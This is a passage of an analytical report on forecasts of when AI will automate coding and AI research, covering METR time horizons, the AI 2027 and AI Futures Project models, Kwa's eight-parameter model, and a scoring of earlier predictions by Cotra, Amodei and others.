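| Ten working years (20,000 h) | September 2028 | June 2030 | January 2034 |

Raising the requirement from one working year to three adds about six months if doublings are steady, but only about two if they shorten. In the first column, the agent would meet any requirement by August 2029. The exact requirement therefore matters much less if doubling times shorten than if they lengthen. The starting pace also matters. If doublings steadily take six and a half months instead of four, the date for the one-year requirement moves to April 2031.

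### How *AI 2027* got its dates

The coding forecast behind *AI 2027* applied this calculation to the superhuman coder, the milestone that also requires agents to be very fast and cheap. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. With their median adjustments, the formula is

date = March 2025 + time for n doublings + 4 months − 1.2 months.

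The four months allow for making agents fast and cheap enough. The 1.2 months are subtracted because companies may have better models internally than the ones they have released. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling takes the same time, 45% that each takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. A simulation repeatedly drew a value for each uncertain input and calculated a date. It also assumed progress would speed up as AI began to help with research.

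The two forecasters disagreed most about the required horizon. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, while Lifland's was 10 years, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Spanning that interval takes almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at a steady 4.5 months each. Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on an AI company's real work, measured by how long the best people take. He then multiplied that by 20 to account for the differences between that work and METR's tasks and timing methods.

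Both used an 80% success rate. They argued that a rate somewhat below 50% would be enough if agents' abilities were as well balanced as those of human staff. The agents of 2025 were much more uneven and might have needed over 90%. Both expected a superhuman coder to be more balanced than those agents, so they settled on 80%, which also let them use METR's published figures.

With Lifland's median inputs, the formula gives 2031 if each doubling takes the same time and 2028 if each takes less time than the last. The simulation's median was 2027, so that result depended heavily on progress speeding up. In May 2025 Lifland revised the simulation after feedback, and his median moved to 2029.

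The forecasters' other method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and projected that agents would match the best human on these tasks sometime in 2026. They then estimated how many months it would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to get from such an agent to a superhuman coder.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
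|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Month-long projects at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No ready-made tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation again shortened the forecast wait to account for AI speeding up research. Its medians were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland revised his to 2030 the next month.

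The sizes of the gaps largely determine these dates, and most of those sizes are guesses. FutureSearch's total is more than twice Jurkovic's, mainly because its forecasters expected agents to have more trouble with large codebases, missing feedback and unforeseen problems. The Bun port suggests that 11 months for large codebases was too long, at least for work that tests can check. There is no comparable evidence on missing feedback or unforeseen problems.

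After considering factors outside both methods, Jurkovic gave an overall median of 2028, Lifland 2030 and FutureSearch 2033. All three were later than the scenario's date.

### The AI Futures Model and its anchors

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI development as a feedback loop. It tracks effective compute, the computing power that goes into an AI multiplied by the software's efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. That speeds up research, which improves the software and raises effective compute further. Once coding is fully automated, a second phase models how AI's research taste speeds up progress.

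The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to reach the Automated Coder. The original version based this on METR's time horizons, by choosing a required horizon and estimating how much effective compute each doubling would need. Thomas Kwa criticised this step in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One of the model's 33 parameters sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. By his account, changing that parameter alone could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate the parameter well, because time horizons are poorly defined.

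According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also cut the horizon he requires from three years to one, again at 80% success. He shortened his doubling time to about four months, and Lifland shortened his to about four and a half. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the simple steady-doubling forecast above, the same cut in the required horizon would bring the date forward by only about six months.

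By August the group had accepted much of the criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and that no finite horizon might correspond to the Automated Coder. They added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' coding. They prefer uplift and also offer a version simple enough to work out by hand. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift that corresponds to the Automated Coder, and d the time that u − 1 takes to double, then

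wait = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. After the subtraction, going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The formula is much less sensitive to the requirement than a method whose plausible requirements range from a month to centuries.

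Its weak point is the estimate of today's uplift, which depends partly on how productive people feel. Lifland and colleagues cite an April survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4, METR's trial results of 1.04 to 1.2, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research work. METR believes its figures are too low because of which developers took part. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027. The doubling time also comes largely from surveys. Lifland and colleagues argue that a constant exaggeration wouldn't affect it much, but people may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

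All three methods gave similar dates in August, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had built the methods separately, but the same three people chose the inputs, and the rest of the simulation was the same each time.

Their August forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. All three assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Differences between the authors' forecasts have also confused outsiders. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the new model had moved the forecast for automated coding to the 2030s, about three years later than in the scenario. It also quoted a post on X in which Kokotajlo wrote that the group's forecasts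 had already been later than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still". The group then explained in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that its medians had shifted gradually. It also made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on its website instead of Lifland's.

### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative leaves out time horizons altogether. It has two equations:

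S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

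In this model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI handles half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. Automation never reaches 100%, so the model has no exact equivalent of the Automated Coder. It also treats coding and research taste as one skill, so 99% automation includes much more than writing software.

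Kwa assumed that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If these rates stayed constant, AI started at 37.5% of tasks, and 1/v was 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, AI would reach 99% in late 2031, after a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the ends of his range, the date would be around the end of 2028 if 1/v was 1.5 and in spring 2034 if it was 4.2.

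The full simulation gives a median date of 2032. It includes a slowdown in computing power after 2029 and faster research from automation. In Kwa's tests, v and β affected the date most. The split between labour and computing power mattered little, because both grow quickly in the model.

Kwa describes several of the assumptions in METR's note as deliberately conservative, including that AI never automates everything and that its progress doesn't speed itself up through ever-shorter doublings. The model also assumes that extra computing power can make up for scarce labour more easily than in the AI Futures Model, which favours faster progress. Kwa wrote the note in about 15 hours, based the inputs on educated guesses, and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He also doesn't expect to be able to test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

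He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. A wall here means something like slower growth in labour and computing power around 2030, with no new kind of model design and nothing new for companies to scale up. Many people who expect slow progress predict roughly that, so his conclusion doesn't rule out their view.

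### Adjusting for real work only once

Witkin's objection that METR's tasks are too unlike real jobs applies to every date based on time horizons. The AI Futures Project has defended the benchmark as the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, but the best available measure could still be a poor one. A better defence is that Lifland's required horizon already allowed for the mismatch. He set it 20 times as long on METR's tasks as on real work, which is within the 15- to 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and Naam's figure for OpenAI.

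A forecast can therefore use benchmark figures throughout or real-work figures throughout, and the two should roughly agree. Steady four-month doublings from 3.1 hours in April 2026 reach Lifland's benchmark requirement of ten years in June 2030. The same doublings from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026 reach his real-work requirement of six months, or 1,000 hours, in October 2030. Combining Naam's 16 minutes with the ten-year requirement gives March 2032, but that counts the gap between benchmarks and real work twice.

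The two calculations agree only if real-work horizons double as fast as benchmark horizons, which Naam disputes. Redwood Research wrote in March that the gap between company tasks and METR's didn't seem to be growing rapidly. Naam's evidence is newer and more detailed, but it covers only a few unusual months at one company. If real-work horizons took eight months to double, the October 2030 date would move to September 2034. Forecasts would therefore improve more from data on how fast real-work horizons grow than from a better estimate of the gap today.

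### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the report to calculate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Such a system could presumably do a coding staff's work too, so the forecast implies that agents would replace the coders by then. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

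They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

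The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several depend on about a year of data from Anthropic, so if METR or Anthropic misinterpreted that year, the error would affect all of them. Also requiring the model's runs to have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the predicted date later.

Keeping only the matching runs is reasonable if METR's estimate is correct. But even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the model's probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Suppose METR would certainly report a speed-up of this size if it existed, and would mistakenly report one 10% of the time if it didn't. METR's report would then raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to only about 30%, or from 20% to about 70%.

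A starting figure of 4% was probably too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and he found it strange that METR and others were surprised. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. The evidence supports moving the forecasts earlier, but a median of 2027 depends on METR's central estimate being about right.

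### What other forecasters expect

AI companies have announced earlier dates than most outsiders. OpenAI aims to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028 and said publicly that it was making strong progress, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic has predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true. Redwood Research's March post on easy-to-verify tasks put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%.

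Larger groups have mostly forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than automated coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050. Together, those answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. In the survey, an AI counts as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast in July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". All of these forecasts predate METR's November report.

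| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Median or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
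| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development | 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Sceptics tend not to offer a competing date. The psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed the story in *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent, and Fazl Barez of Oxford told the newspaper that he disagreed with its timeline. Naam criticises the forecasts in much more detail, but accepts that about seven doublings would close even a hundredfold gap, so his case for a long delay depends on the doublings taking longer.

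### Definitions or speed?

The two Metaculus questions show how much a definition can matter. The site's users forecast one kind of general AI more than four years later than the other, although they should expect much the same pace of progress for both. Definitions probably also explain much of the gap between either date and the experts' 2050, since agents could replace a coding staff long before AI outperformed top professionals in law, medicine and every other office job.

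This explanation applies less to forecasts of the Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition, model and assumption about slowdowns, but their medians were 26 months apart. The difference must come from their inputs and their judgement of what the model omits. Their uncertainty differed even more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070.

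In August, Lifland expected one milestone to be reached in 2030, but by November he expected a more demanding one in 2027. His definitions hadn't changed, so nearly all of that shift came from expecting faster progress. People who forecast the automation of AI companies' own work therefore disagree mainly about speed. Differences between their forecasts and surveys about AGI reflect both disagreements about speed and large differences in definition.

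The forecasts are also harder to compare because the AI Futures dates assume no deliberate slowdown, while Metaculus forecasters have to allow for one. A forecaster who expects the Automated Coder in late 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 50% chance of a two-year pause before then, would move half of the probability to late 2029 or later. That forecaster could enter a much later date on Metaculus than Kokotajlo's while agreeing with him completely about the technology.

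## Scoring earlier forecasts of coding progress

Most of these dates are years away, but forecasters have also made shorter-term predictions about coding that can now be checked. Comparing those predictions with what happened shows how far off such forecasts tend to be, and whether they are usually too high or too low.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters should fix the question, the deadline and the source that will settle it before the outcome is known, because anyone who already knows the outcome can choose the reading of the question that suits them. *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a prediction market on the website Manifold, is a good example. Its creators chose AI Digest, which ran a forecasting survey on the same question, as the source. They also stated which systems would count and which score range would win if the result fell exactly on a boundary.

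In one snapshot, traders gave a 59% chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be between 75% and 85%. The best score turned out to be 81%. A common way to score such a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The traders' score is log2(0.59), or −0.76 bits, where numbers closer to zero are better. Dividing the probability equally among the market's six ranges would have scored −2.58 bits. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so a fair comparison uses forecasts made on the same date.

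Forecasts given as ranges can be scored by how often outcomes fall inside them. A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the outcome 60% of the time, so one miss proves little. If only two of ten such ranges contained the outcome, the forecaster was probably overconfident. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get two or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

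The last step is to separate errors about a measure from errors about its consequences. A forecaster might have correctly predicted a score of 81% on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that agents would fix 81% of real bugs acceptably. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed, which leaves about 40%. The whole error would have come from converting the score into useful work. The gap between scores and useful work still exists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

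### Predicting SWE-bench Verified

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) that in January 2026 the best public agents would score 87% and agents with "low elicitation", meaning a simple harness with little tuning, would score 54%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks on their harness and 62.2% on the best public one.

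Their method has two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of record-setting models by release date. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, σ, that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

To choose a method, they ran a backtest, which checks how well a method would have predicted known results. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's results. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points. The "common factor" is a single score that captures much of what a model's results on different benchmarks have in common.

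| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through the common factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

They used release date and Elo, the second-best combination, because almost all leading models had Elo ratings. The backtest was easier than the real forecast in one respect, because some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecast extended about ten months ahead. The backtest also used general benchmarks, such as maths and science questions, rather than tests of coding agents.

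The best score at the deadline was 80.9%, so the forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is within the typical error in the backtest. But Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. Their curve also allowed scores of up to 100%, which was too high for a benchmark with so many faulty tasks. Scoring the 54% forecast is harder, because it requires running a model from January 2026 on the same simple harness rather than a better one.

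The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted 85% by "mid-2025". A co-author later explained, in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), that this meant the end of August. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), put the best score by that date at 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* used scores of 80% for August and 82% for late September, and called the prediction remarkably close. These higher figures probably come from letting a model make several attempts and choosing the best. They can't belong to the same series as AI Digest's, which reached only 81% at the end of December.

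The starting score is also disputed. The AI Futures Project used 72%, and from there the score rose by only 2.5 points, 19% of the predicted 13. A commenter on tdo's post put the best score in April at about 64%, and from there the score rose by half the predicted amount. Choosing the source of the scores in advance would have prevented both disagreements.

AI Digest's survey forecast 88% for the end of 2025, which was also too high. These three misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than they appear, because they concern the same benchmark in the same year.

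### Grading a whole scenario

The AI Futures Project also compared the rest of 2025 with its scenario and concluded that the quantities it had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its descriptions of events were on schedule. The 65% depends on how the group weighted its predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally would give those seven nearly half the weight and raise the figure to 75%, so the group averaged by category instead.

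It can be hard to decide which forecast of time horizons to grade. Testing the group's April 2025 model means comparing METR's 80% horizons with a typical run that matched the scenario's speed, and the horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in that run. But the graph the group originally published, which is what readers saw, contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on it.

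OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted in the scenario. Respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

Early grades can change. In early 2026 the group marked AI's speed-up of software research as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. By November it put AI's effect on Anthropic's progress at 1.7 times. That is about on schedule, since the scenario's figure for the end of 2026 was 1.9 times, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

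Time horizons, by contrast, are behind the forecast. At the scenario's speed, the model predicted an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. The latest reported horizon is about a work week, presumably at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is around eight hours. One more doubling by December would bring it to about 16 hours, far short of the predicted 120.

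### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, so her median implied a doubling time of nearly six months.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Doubling every four months for the remaining 10.8 months gives

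12 × 2^(10.8/4) ≈ 78 hours,

almost twice her 80th percentile. If her uncertainty was symmetric when measured in doublings, she gave such a high result only about a 3% chance. Her error would then be mainly about the growth rate, because she had stayed close to the long-term trend when recent doublings were faster. The February measurement was also very uncertain, however. Starting from the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, the same calculation gives 34 hours, which is inside her range.

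The latest measured value, about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, fits the four-month trend. Faisal also cites a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would raise February's 12 hours to 96 by the end of December. Cotra's forecast is for that date, and the outcome will probably be above her range.

METR has changed its task suite twice since Cotra made her forecast, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. The horizons could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks changes the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, in which case Astra's 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours. If Cotra was predicting the number METR would publish, such an error doesn't make her forecast more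 accurate, but it matters to anyone who uses the number to judge what agents can do.

Weeks after her forecast, Cotra wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. To get there from 40 hours in early September, the horizon would have to double about every three months, so her revision may turn out slightly too high. She also wondered whether the measure would still be meaningful at that length, since several people can usually share a project that would take one person many months. A colleague had suggested timing a large team instead, but METR would then be measuring something different from what she forecast.

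She didn't change her forecast of the consequences in the same way. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after the February result 10% again felt about right to her. People still do much of that work. If that remains true on 31 December, the outcome will be the one she thought most likely, but it won't show whether 10% was a better forecast than 1%.

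### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote that the change he predicted could eliminate thousands of jobs. A photo caption with the article changed "may" to "will". Amodei had also said that programmers would still need to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions, so they would not necessarily have lost their jobs even if AI wrote most code.

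Dario Amodei didn't specify whose code his prediction covered. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that, for the industry as a whole, it was nowhere near coming true when it was due. In October 2025 Amodei claimed that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this as "on many teams".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote, on average, about 50% of the code the company merged. Counting all useful code, including throwaway scripts, would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would have understood Amodei's prediction that way. Redwood Research interpreted him as giving the prediction about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, and so a 35% chance of failing. A sceptic who had given failure an 80% chance would have outscored him by log2(0.80/0.35), or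 1.2 bits.

If Anthropic's later figure of over 80% for May 2026 means less than 90%, Amodei's prediction was at least eight months early even for his own company. In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggested that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. It described Amodei's remarks as too simple rather than badly wrong. But it offered no measurement and appeared six months after the deadline.

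### Do the errors lean one way?

People often conclude that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate effects on jobs and output. The table tests this against the forecasts above and three others: the time savings developers expected in METR's 2025 trial, and two forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt, one from Redwood Research's March 2026 post and one that Zvi reports.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome so far | Error |
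|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | Early 2025 | 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple harness | Early 2025 | 54% in January 2026 | No comparable score | Unscored |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | 85% by August 2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% | Too high |
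| *AI 2027*, 80% time horizon | April 2025 | 120 hours by end of 2026 | Perhaps 8 hours | Probably too high |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon | January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Probably too low |
| Greenblatt, easily checked tasks | Before March 2026 | 4 times METR's horizon | About 20 times | Too low |
| Amodei, code written by AI | March 2025 | 90% within 3–6 months | About 50% at Anthropic | Too high |
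| Developers in METR's trial | 2025 | 24% less time | 19% more time | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, OpenAI's revenue | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| AI Digest survey, revenue | 2025 | About half the outcome | About twice the forecast | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, speed-up of research | April 2025 | 1.9 times by end of 2026 | About 1.7 times | Roughly right |
| Greenblatt, speed-up of progress | 2026 | 1.15–1.3 times | About 1.7 times | Too low |

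These forecasts don't follow the usual pattern. Four of the six scored forecasts of benchmarks and time horizons were too high or probably will be. Of the six about code, work and money, two were too high, three were too low and one was roughly right. The table has no forecast of jobs because the prediction about "thousands of jobs" had no date or way to count them.

The errors correlate better with the year people made the forecasts. Six of the nine scored forecasts from 2025 were too high, and all three of the later ones were too low. Forecasters in early 2025 expected faster progress than they got that year, and those who then expected a moderate pace underestimated progress in 2026. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. With so few independent cases, this pattern could be chance, but it is a reason not to apply a fixed correction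 in either direction. Cotra's result suggests using wider ranges instead.

The table also depends on which forecasts people remember. John Gruber of Daring Fireball had put Amodei's prediction in his calendar because he expected to laugh at it a year later. Suppose that, of 100 forecasts, 20 are far too high, 20 are far too low and 60 are close. If people retell half of those that were far too high and a tenth of the rest, a reader would hear about ten overestimates, two underestimates and six close ones, and would wrongly conclude that forecasters usually exaggerate. Researchers who write about their own underestimates, as Cotra and Greenblatt did, skew the sample the other way.

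The annual State of AI Report avoids this problem by grading all its predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025. This record still doesn't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because that depends on how likely they thought each prediction was. Getting 48% right is much better than expected for predictions they gave a 20% chance, and much worse for predictions they gave 90%.

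Zvi repeats in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reacted too late to signs of faster progress at Anthropic. Anyone who expects the next report to bring their date forward should move it now. But some forecasters expect progress to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast covers another year.
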